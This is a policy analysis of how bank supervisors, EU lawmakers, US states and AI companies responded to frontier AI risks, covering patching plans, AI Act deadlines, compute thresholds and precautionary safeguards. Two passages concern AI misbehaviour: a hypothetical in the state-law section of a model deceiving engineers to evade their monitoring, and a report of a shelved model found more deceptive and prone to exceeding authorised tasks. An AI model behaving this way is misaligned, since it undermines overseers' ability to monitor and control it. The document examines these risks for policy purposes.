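The ECB can compare Bank D's plan with the others and ask how many days the bank has in mind and why it needs twenty months longer than Bank B, which starts from a worse position. Read alone, the plan might look merely cautious. Bank D might have a good reason for needing longer, such as an old payments system that can be changed only a few times a year. Either way, the ECB learns something it could not have known in July, when any repair date it chose for all banks would have been close to a guess. But the comparison works only if banks give numbers, and Buch's letter did not prescribe a common measure.

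Comparing banks also identifies the slowest without showing whether the rest are fast enough. If attackers can use a new flaw within two days, even Bank C is too slow. Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* that the ECB's 2026 review had found deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. The scores are more worrying, because a deficiency can be minor. When most banks are weak, a plan that matches the average is poor, so the ECB needs a standard that doesn't depend on how other banks perform, such as the time attackers take to use a new flaw.

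The ECB has so far disclosed little about what the plans contained. In its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for the finance ministers' meeting on 9 November, the ECB said that it was assessing the plans to find areas for improvement and would share feedback on good practices. It described its role in this area as raising awareness, setting expectations and sharing information. This was milder than its language on credit risk, where it said it would escalate its measures if it had relevant findings. Ten days later the ECB (2026) announced that capital requirements would stay broadly stable for 2027 and that it would focus on banks' financial and operational resilience. Higher capital requirements would not have fixed security flaws directly, but imposing them on the worst-performing banks might have made those banks' directors take the problem more seriously.

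On 7 December Buch said the assessment was still under way, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). That was 37 days after the deadline, nearly a third of the time banks had been given to write the plans. The ECB needs time to read roughly a hundred plans properly, and hasty feedback could mislead banks. But a bank that is unsure whether its plan is adequate may delay the expensive parts until it hears from the ECB, so a longer review could leave it exposed for longer.

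### Relief from other duties

Staff who can write a credible plan for faster patching often do the patching too. To free some of their time, the ECB moved the annual collection of its IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider changes to inspections and other reviews case by case, which could include more time for older recommendations outside the letter's main areas if they would occupy much of a bank's technology-risk staff.

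Few of the supervisors in the earlier cases postponed an old duty to make room for a new one, and the idea deserves copying. The gain is limited, however, because the ECB postponed the questionnaire instead of cancelling it. Suppose the plan takes a bank 20 weeks of specialists' time and the questionnaire takes 15. Postponing the questionnaire cuts the autumn's paperwork from 35 weeks to 20, but the other 15 weeks return in February, when the bank should be in the middle of the repairs it has promised. The ECB could have reduced the total work by dropping any questions that the plan had already answered.

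The ECB gave up information by granting the relief. A questionnaire completed in September would have given it a second account of each bank's systems, a month before the plans arrived. An examiner could have compared the two and asked why a bank that reported hundreds of outdated machines in the questionnaire had budgeted to replace only a few in its plan.

Banks can also make time for security work by setting aside other changes. HSBC's technology teams will set aside non-mandatory system changes because of security warnings about AI and encryption, EconoTimes reported on 4 December. Many American banks restricted changes in the second half of 1999 for a related reason, but they knew they could resume in January. The threat from AI has no end date, and some work a bank may class as optional, such as retiring an old system, would make the bank safer.

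### How other authorities responded to the same models

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published its warning on the same day as the ECB's letter. The ESRB is an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system and issues warnings and recommendations to other authorities. It called the new models a source of systemic risk. According to Canepa, its scenarios included state-backed spying, coordinated attacks on payment and settlement systems, and a gradual loss of trust in smaller banks. Misinformation could make the attacks worse. Depositors might withdraw their money from banks that seemed less secure than others, or investors might withdraw theirs from whole countries for the same reason.

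The three European Supervisory Authorities also issued a joint statement calling for a consistent, risk-based approach across financial sectors, according to PwC Plus' *EBA, EIOPA and ESMA call for enhanced governance and consistent supervision*. Consistency matters for deadlines because an insurer and a bank may depend on the same software company, which cannot easily prioritize both.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called the ECB's warning "sensible" but did not want to copy its approach. "It's not about issuing edicts," he told reporters on 7 July. He preferred to bring firms together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. Canepa noted that the Bank had long given British banks firm advice on cyber defence without setting public deadlines.

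The British and ECB approaches differ less than the word "edicts" implies. The ECB did not order any particular repair, and British banks had been required since March 2025 to keep their important services within the disruption limits they had set. A British bank that lost its payments system for a week because of an unpatched flaw could therefore be breaking that rule. The difference is that Bailey declined to ask every bank for a new document by a public date.

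Press accounts also contrasted the ECB's letter with a speech the same day by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who favoured a "lighter supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses of AI inside banks. That phrase is poor evidence of how the Federal Reserve would treat attacks from outside, because a supervisor can reasonably require little of a bank that uses AI to summarise meetings and still be strict if the bank leaves a public server unpatched. The speech did differ from the letter in emphasis, as Bowman concentrated on making innovation easier.

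American supervisors also paused some cyber examinations, and New York's regulator issued guidance. Pausing an examination gives a bank's security staff time back, as the ECB's postponed questionnaire did, but it carries more risk. The supervisor loses an outside check, rather than just the bank's own description of its systems, and the bank capital cases suggest that firms are slow to report bad news about themselves until an examiner arrives.

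Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, expects cyberattacks to become a more important risk to the country's financial centre over the next three years. Netzwoche's *Finma rechnet mit steigenden Cyberrisiken für den Finanzsektor* (2026) reported FINMA's view that AI makes attacks faster and more precise, leaving institutions less and less time to react. The Singaporean and Australian governments' cybersecurity agencies published advice on frontier models, and Buch listed both documents in an annex for European banks, alongside British, Canadian and EU guidance. The technical advice was therefore easy to share across borders, and the authorities differed mainly over whether to set a deadline for following it.

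### The repairs that banks cannot make themselves

About one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks began with an outside provider, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). A bank can promise in its plan to patch its own servers within four days, but it can only ask a supplier to do the same. Buch wanted contracts and service agreements to reflect the need for faster patching, but four months is a short time to renegotiate them with a supplier many times the bank's size.

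In December, Clancy reported calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies (*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, 2026). DORA already gives EU overseers a way to act on patching, by sending recommendations to the 19 designated providers. Providers have 60 days to respond, so a recommendation on patching times sent on 7 July would have had an answer by 5 September, eight weeks before the banks' plans were due. The banks could then have based their plans on what their suppliers had agreed to do.

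Malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share of the major incidents in the same data, which is a reason to be careful with speed. A bank that tests its patches less in order to install them faster may prevent a rare attack but cause more ordinary outages. Buch acknowledged this risk by asking for rapid changes that kept operations stable. Past incidents are a weak guide to the future, though, if attacks are becoming easier to carry out while mistakes stay about as frequent.

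### Were four months too long or too short?

The ECB gave banks 116 days, from 7 July to 31 October. In 1998, American regulators gave banks 81 days, from 10 April to 30 June, to write their plans for testing Year 2000 repairs. Those banks had received general instructions nearly a year earlier and knew exactly what fault they were looking for, so the ECB's deadline doesn't seem generous by comparison.

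Banks that began work in April, when their competitors' chief executives were being briefed, had more than six months to prepare. The ECB's meetings in the spring also gave other banks a fair hint of what was coming. Banks that waited for the letter had less than four months, and since they had paid the least attention, they probably had the most to do.

The deadline for the plan matters less than whether a bank starts repairs before submitting it. Suppose a bank needs eight months to repair its internet-facing systems. If it starts when it submits its plan, it finishes at the end of June 2027, almost fifteen months after the Mythos announcement. If it starts on the day of the letter and writes the plan alongside the repairs, it finishes in early March, after about eleven months. In the model from the first section, with a risk that begins in April 2026 and doubles every six months, the bank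 that waits incurs about 80 per cent more exposure in total. The growth rate is only an assumption, but a bank could realistically wait, since boards often require a plan before they approve large budgets. Buch told banks to take immediate measures but set a deadline only for the plan.

New models also appeared before the plans arrived. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, eight days before the deadline. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, but the model still scored 81 per cent on a hacking test, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that the model's weights, the files needed to run it, became public on 4 November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was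 also in use by October (AFP, *‘Mixed feelings’*, 2026).

A bank could have written its plan in August on the assumption that the most dangerous tools were behind their makers' access controls. Four days after it submitted the plan, anyone with enough computing power could download a model with considerable hacking skill. Much of the plan would still be useful, because an accurate list of systems, faster patching and a divided network help against any attacker, whichever model they use. The ECB was therefore wise not to tie its request to Mythos. The bank's estimates of who might attack and how soon are most likely to go out of date, along with the order of repairs based on them and the repair dates the bank thought were soon enough.

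The ECB made some allowance for this. It said it might organise further events or workshops depending on its assessments and on developments in frontier AI, and its supervisory teams can ask a bank to revise its plan at any time. But in the letter, the ECB set no date for a revision and specified no development that would require one. A short update every three months, limited to what had changed, would have taken banks little work.

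### Planning for a model that banks could not use

In July, euro-area banks had no access to Mythos, so they could not test it on their own software. They had to plan from published descriptions and the advice of people who had seen more. A bank might spend money on the wrong systems because it did not know which of its old programs the model could break.

This is a fair objection to demanding a precise repair timetable in October, but a much weaker one to asking for a plan at all. Most of what Buch requested did not depend on Mythos, and a bank that does not know which of its servers face the internet would learn little from a list of ten thousand new flaws. Access to Mythos would have helped most at banks that were already well run. It also has risks, and Buch wanted banks to assess AI-based scanning tools thoroughly before using them and to keep people in control of them.

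The lack of access strengthens the case for Bailey's meetings. If a few organisations can use a restricted model, their findings will help the other banks more than another statement of principle, and a bank may discuss its weaknesses more freely in a private meeting than in a document its supervisor will assess. But everyone can leave a meeting intending to act without having agreed a date. A supervisor can use both meetings and deadlines, and the ECB's letter did encourage banks to exchange information about vulnerabilities and repairs.

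### Asking for a repair instead of a description of one

A common criticism of requiring a plan by a set date is that a bank can meet the deadline without fixing the problem. A bank with an October deadline and 60 unpatched servers, for example, can hire consultants to write eighty pages about the servers instead of patching them. Nearly three-quarters of lenders had poor scores in the ECB's review, so there is a real risk that badly prepared banks will submit polished plans.

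A common repair date, though, would have been hard to choose well. The ECB did not know in July how long the work would take at each bank. If it had ordered all of them, starting in October, to patch every internet-facing system within three days, some would have complied by skipping tests. Requiring a plan also forces directors to make decisions about money and staff that only they can make. Asking for a plan first is clearly right for slow work, such as replacing a system that has run customer accounts for thirty years.

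If the ECB made a mistake, it was to set the same deadline and ask for the same kind of evidence for fast and slow work. It could have asked for a complete list of internet-facing systems by the end of August, since a bank needs one before it can plan anything. It could then have asked each bank to install a harmless update on all those systems as an exercise and report by 31 October how long this took. The plan for replacing old technology could have waited until the end of the year. The ECB would have learned more from a time the bank had measured itself, such as 19 days, than it can from most plans.

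Supervisors could still run the exercise in 2027. Banks have now proposed their own dates, and Buch's annex encourages them to adopt measurable limits, including for how often they patch. A supervisory team could pick one of those limits and ask the bank, without warning, to show that it can meet it that week.

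## The EU AI Act: fixed dates and the proposal to wait for standards

The ECB could ask banks for plans at short notice because DORA already bound them. To regulate AI systems themselves, the EU wrote a new law, the AI Act. Its legislators fixed the compliance dates in 2024, before the technical standards that firms were meant to follow existed, and the standards then ran late. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, proposed delaying the duties on high-risk systems until it had confirmed that firms had the means to comply. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, postponed the duties but refused to make the start date depend on the standards.

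### The dates chosen in 2024

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices outright and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which come in two kinds. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, and brings in AI that serves a safety function in products such as lifts and medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) sets out the timetable, which originally ran as follows:

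| Original date | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices, and a duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, rules for authorities and outside assessors, and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for Annex III systems, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
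| 2 August 2027 | Rules for Annex I systems |

Firms had six months to stop a banned practice, two years to prepare a listed high-risk use, and three years for AI in a regulated product. This order is sensible because a firm can stop a practice fairly quickly, but the provider of a high-risk system must check the training data, document the design, arrange human oversight, and test how well the system handles errors and attacks. The maker of a regulated product, such as a lift, must also fit this work into the product's existing approval process.

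### Why the high-risk duties depended on standards

The Act describes these duties in general terms. Suppose a company sells software that rates job applicants out of 100 and, on average, scores women three points lower than equally qualified men. The company must look for such bias and reduce it, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure the gap or how small it has to be.

A harmonised standard is meant to supply that kind of detail. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a firm that follows it has met the corresponding duty (the "presumption of conformity"). Standards are voluntary, so the software company could comply without one, but it would then have to defend its own choice of method, possibly to an official who prefers another.

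Late standards are a bigger problem for some manufacturers than for others. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI. Otherwise it needs an outside assessor, and member states were also late in appointing these assessors.

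The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final. The standards were due in April 2025, which would have left firms about 15 months to apply them. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, two months after the first high-risk duties were originally due to start. The rest were still in development. Firms that apply the standards in December 2027 will be using documents the Commission requested four and a half years earlier, before most of today's AI products existed.

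### A start date that depended on the Commission

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, tied the deadlines to the Commission's confirmation that adequate support for compliance was available. After that confirmation, firms would have six months to comply for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems. If no confirmation came in time, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

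Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* pointed out that the countdown to compliance would start with the Commission's decision, not when standards became available, so the standards bodies had less power than it might seem. The Commission could also count its own guidelines and specifications as support, which meant it could have acted without a complete set of standards. But it would then have been judging whether its own preparations were good enough for the law to start applying.

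Firms could not predict that decision. William Fry, a law firm, told clients in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) that nobody knew when the standards or the decision would come, or whether the proposal would pass. It advised them to keep preparing for August 2026. The date later moved, so firms that ignored this advice saved the money others had spent preparing for it, and lost nothing.

The Commission carried out no impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept for the start date, since Parliament and the Council found another option within four months. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The estimate covers firms' administrative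 costs but not any harm to job applicants ranked by unchecked software during the delay.

### How the trigger disappeared

The Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and chose fixed dates. Two parliamentary committees did the same five days later, by 101 votes to nine with eight abstentions. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) reports that the committees rejected the trigger because it would create unacceptable uncertainty.

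Both institutions had agreed on the dates. Negotiators had hoped for a deal in late April but still disagreed about the products in Annex I, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They settled on 7 May after nine hours of talks, Agence Europe reported in *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Bracy noted in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* that the approaching August date put them under considerable pressure. If they had failed, the high-risk duties would have begun without any harmonised standards.

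Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the date it was meant to postpone. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called this "the very last minute". The dates that now apply come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force | Delay |
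|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The regulation drops the trigger entirely. The preamble attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, but gives no reason for dropping the trigger. For legal certainty, it states that the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in due time. A preamble explains a law but creates no duty by itself, so the regulation sets no binding date for the standards. The Commission does have deadlines for some of its own guidance. For instance, its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start.

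Parliament said in its statement on the deal, republished in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, that the postponement would ensure that standards and support were in place. A later date makes that more likely, but CEN and CENELEC could still miss the December 2027 date, as they missed their April 2025 deadline.

### Businesses disagreed about the clock

Industry mostly wanted more time but, according to Niestadt's summary of the responses, disagreed over how to set the new deadlines. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for fixed dates and named the two that became law. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the duties tied to standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications associations asked for a full year after the standards were in place. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, trade unions and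 other groups, also supported the link to standards.

The split probably reflects what each group can afford. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to interpret a vague duty, and benefits most from having a fixed date to plan for. A firm of twenty people may have no realistic way to comply until someone publishes a method for doing so.

Consumer and civil society groups objected to the delay. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, raised it among several concerns about the proposal, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory also regretted it. NGOs and citizens who answered the Commission's consultation disputed that the timeline needed changing at all. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) instead criticises the amendment because the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and describes the changes as "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels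 to gain time. If the duties are the problem, firms will be in much the same position in December 2027 as in 2026.

### What a readiness trigger would have changed

The adopted dates are the same as the long-stop dates in the Commission's proposal, so the proposed trigger could only have made the duties apply earlier, as the table shows for Annex III systems.

| The Commission confirms that support is ready | Start of duties under the proposal | Start of duties under the adopted law |
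|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 2 June 2027 or later | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

By choosing fixed dates, Parliament and the Council gained certainty but gave up the chance of an earlier start. The public may not have lost much, because only one standard had been published by October 2026. Unless the Commission had relied on guidelines, it would have struggled to confirm readiness before the spring. Still, critics of delay had more to gain from the proposed trigger than the debate suggested.

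Late standards also have the same effect under both designs. If the standards appear on 1 October 2027, firms get two months to apply them. Only a trigger without a long-stop date would guarantee the full six months, and the duties would then start on 1 April 2028. But companies that will have to comply have experts on the standards committees, and under such a trigger those companies could delay the law by prolonging the drafting. There is no evidence that anyone did this with the AI standards, but legislators shouldn't give companies a reason to.

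If the rules take effect only when standards are ready, with no final date, late standards delay protection for the people the law is meant to protect. With a fixed date, firms must instead guess what an authority will accept. I expect a fixed date to create more pressure to finish the standards, since it gives firms a reason to want them.

Parliament and the Council could also have postponed only the high-risk duties that depend on a standard, but they postponed the whole group. A firm needs a standard to know how much bias is acceptable, but it can describe its system in writing and name the people who oversee it without one. In the same regulation, the legislators considered one harm urgent enough to act on without waiting for a standard. They banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, about four months after the regulation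 came into force. Providers of image generators that could foreseeably produce such material must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, a requirement at least as vague as many of the postponed duties.

The EU may find it harder to persuade firms that it won't move the dates again, now that it has done so once. The amendment took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the Commission would have to propose a second postponement by late March 2027 for it to take effect before the December duties do, so firms should have a fairly good idea by the summer whether those duties will start on time.

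### Systems sold before the deadline

The postponement also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A single sale before that date qualifies the whole model for the exemption. If the invented software company first sells its product in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the duties, whereas if it first sells in January 2028, it must comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but other systems have no final date.

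A 16-month delay therefore exempts another 16 months' worth of products. Many will soon lose the exemption, because AI companies redesign their products often. But the exemption gives a company a reason to release a system early and then avoid improving it, which is at odds with the law's safety purpose. The European outsourcing guidelines of 2019 avoided this problem by setting a final deadline for old contracts.

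### General-purpose models: duties first, fines a year later

The EU took another approach to general-purpose models, applying its rules before harmonised standards existed. From 2 August 2025, providers had to document their models and publish summaries of the training data, and providers of the most powerful models had further duties. The Act identifies the most powerful models mainly by the computing power used to train them. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for these duties, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

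A code of practice, drafted by independent experts with comments from companies, researchers and civil society groups, filled the gap. Providers can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply. The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it late too, on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following it does not bring a presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to give such codes general legal force across the EU.

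A code suits this part of the industry because the few companies that build the leading models can all help draft it, whereas thousands of firms sell or use high-risk systems, in fields as different as recruitment and lifts. Drafters can also revise a code faster than a formal standard, which matters when the models change every few months. The weakness is that a company can decline to sign. It must still obey the Act, but the authorities then have to judge its methods without an agreed text.

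The Commission could not fine providers for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026, a year after the rules began to apply. Similarly, the bans on prohibited practices applied six months before the penalties for breaking them.

A year without fines gives honest companies time to correct mistakes in their first reports, and lets officials learn what a good report looks like. It also leaves the public relying on companies' goodwill while the technology advances. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, the Commission could not fine any provider for another four months.

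The EU could have treated high-risk systems the same way, by starting the duties in August 2026 and the fines in December 2027. Firms would have had to make a reasonable attempt, and authorities could have used the early documents to see which duties needed a standard. This would have worked for software that providers may assess themselves, but it would have been much harder for products that need an outside certificate, because manufacturers can't sell those while they wait for an assessor, even if fines are delayed.

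## Frontier AI thresholds: duties that start with a model's compute or capability

The EU's high-risk duties start on fixed dates, but its strictest rules for general-purpose models start when a company uses enough computing power to train one. California and New York have laws with the same kind of trigger. Several AI companies have also promised to add safeguards if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. A company knows before training begins how much computing power it will use, but that amount is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Testing the finished model gives better evidence of its abilities, though it happens later and can give the wrong answer.

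### Why laws count computing operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train a model. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learns by processing text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. A common estimate is

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six covers about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

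Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The company then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. If this adds 2 × 10^24 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The company would need about nine times that total to reach the 10^26 threshold in California and New York.

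Lawmakers use compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. A compute threshold also spares small firms, which cannot afford to cross it. And a company can tell in advance whether the law will cover it, because it can estimate compute from a budget but cannot test capability until a model is at least partly trained. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces part of the AI Act's preamble, points out that training takes considerable planning and that providers allocate the computing power beforehand.

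### The EU's two-week notice

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will.

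Suppose a company has a cluster of chips that performs 10^19 useful operations a second. On 1 March 2027 it commits the cluster to a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, starting on 1 June. The model crosses the threshold after about 12 days and finishes training after 35, in early July, and the company plans to release it in September. The notice is due by 15 March, almost three months before the model crosses the threshold and about six months before its release. Bank supervisors never had such advance warning from capital ratios. But the Commission would learn only that a large model was coming, because nobody could test in March what it could do.

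The provider can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. A company also cannot avoid the rules for general-purpose models by releasing only a smaller copy. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the Commission counts the original model's compute as well as the compute used to shrink it. The rules for general-purpose models start at a much lower level of compute than those for systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 operations as the marker for a general-purpose model, if the model can also generate language, images or video.

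The duties began on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale into compliance, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Providers will probably have replaced many of those models by then.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

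| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Further test for the heaviest duties | None | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| Start of duties | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
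| First notice or report | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | Public report on the model by the day of its release | Public report by the day of release, and registration with the state |
| Serious incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Risks from internal use | No regular report | Summary every three months | Summary every three months |

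Both states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total. They mostly require developers to write and publish documents and to file reports. A large developer that passes the compute threshold must publish and follow a framework in which it sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes how it will respond when a model reaches them. The framework covers dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

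The two states' incident clocks also start differently. California's starts on "discovering" an incident, while New York's starts when the developer either determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Suppose engineers find strong evidence on 3 May 2027 that a model has deceived them to get around their monitoring, and a company committee confirms it on 17 May. New York's report is due on 6 May. California's is due on 18 May if the engineers' finding counts as the discovery, but the company could argue that the discovery came with the committee's confirmation, which would make the report due on 1 June.

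Both reporting deadlines apply to fewer incidents than one might expect. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe as the laws define it. A loss of control over a model counts on similar terms. Deception like that in the example counts even without injury, but only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An authority that relies on these reports could therefore fail to learn of the near misses it would most like to study.

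New York lawmakers passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It was due to take effect ninety days later, but Hochul had agreed changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed an amended version that moved the start to January 2027. The original trigger combined 10^26 operations with computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment instead made revenue the test for a large developer. This avoids a problem with cost thresholds, which a later model of the same size could fall below as chips get cheaper.

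New York put its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, in charge of enforcing the reporting rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The department's new AI office, which large developers will fund, made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), little more than three months before the law's start date. By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the state's attorney general had set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

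### From a test result to a safeguard

In an if-then commitment, a company promises to put specified safeguards in place if its model can do a specified dangerous thing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025.

A typical threshold concerns biological weapons. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model can substantially help people with a basic science education to make one. Since the company can't test this by letting people try, it asks 30 science graduates to write a plan. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model, with its usual refusals switched off. Biologists mark the plans out of 100.

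The internet group averages 20 marks and the model group 46, a ratio of 2.3. The company decided beforehand that a ratio below 2 would show the model was safe to release normally, and that a ratio above 4 would show it had crossed the threshold. The result falls between the two, and with only 15 people in each group, the true ratio might be 1.7 or 3. A larger trial would take months, and if the company releases the model with ordinary safeguards in the meantime, it risks releasing one that has crossed the threshold.

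The company can instead act as if the model had crossed the threshold. It adds filters that scan conversations and block those about making weapons, pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and tightens the protection of the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could remove the filters. If the larger trial later shows that the model was harmless, some biologists will have had innocent questions refused for a few months, which does less harm than leaving a dangerous model without these safeguards.

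Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote that it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule it out. In one trial, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent that July. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released models with additional safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

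These precautionary activations are the best part of the record. By requiring evidence of safety rather than evidence of danger, a company avoids the detection lag that made prompt corrective action so late. The method works only if the safeguards are ready before they are needed, as Anthropic's filters were. Otherwise, a company must either hold the model back until they are ready, which may cost it a great deal of money, or break its promise.

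### What companies did when the promise was expensive

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited the decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals don't, the dangerous model arrives anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer, and the company that stopped has less influence over what happens next. But a promise to pause is needed only when a company would rather continue, and the public can't rely on it at those times if the company can withdraw it as competition intensifies.

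On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A test result can therefore stop a release even under commercial pressure, but OpenAI set the standard itself and its next flagship was delayed by only weeks.

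On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making AI more capable. The slowdown was voluntary and came nine months after Anthropic dropped its commitment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and he did not present it as the result of a crossed threshold.

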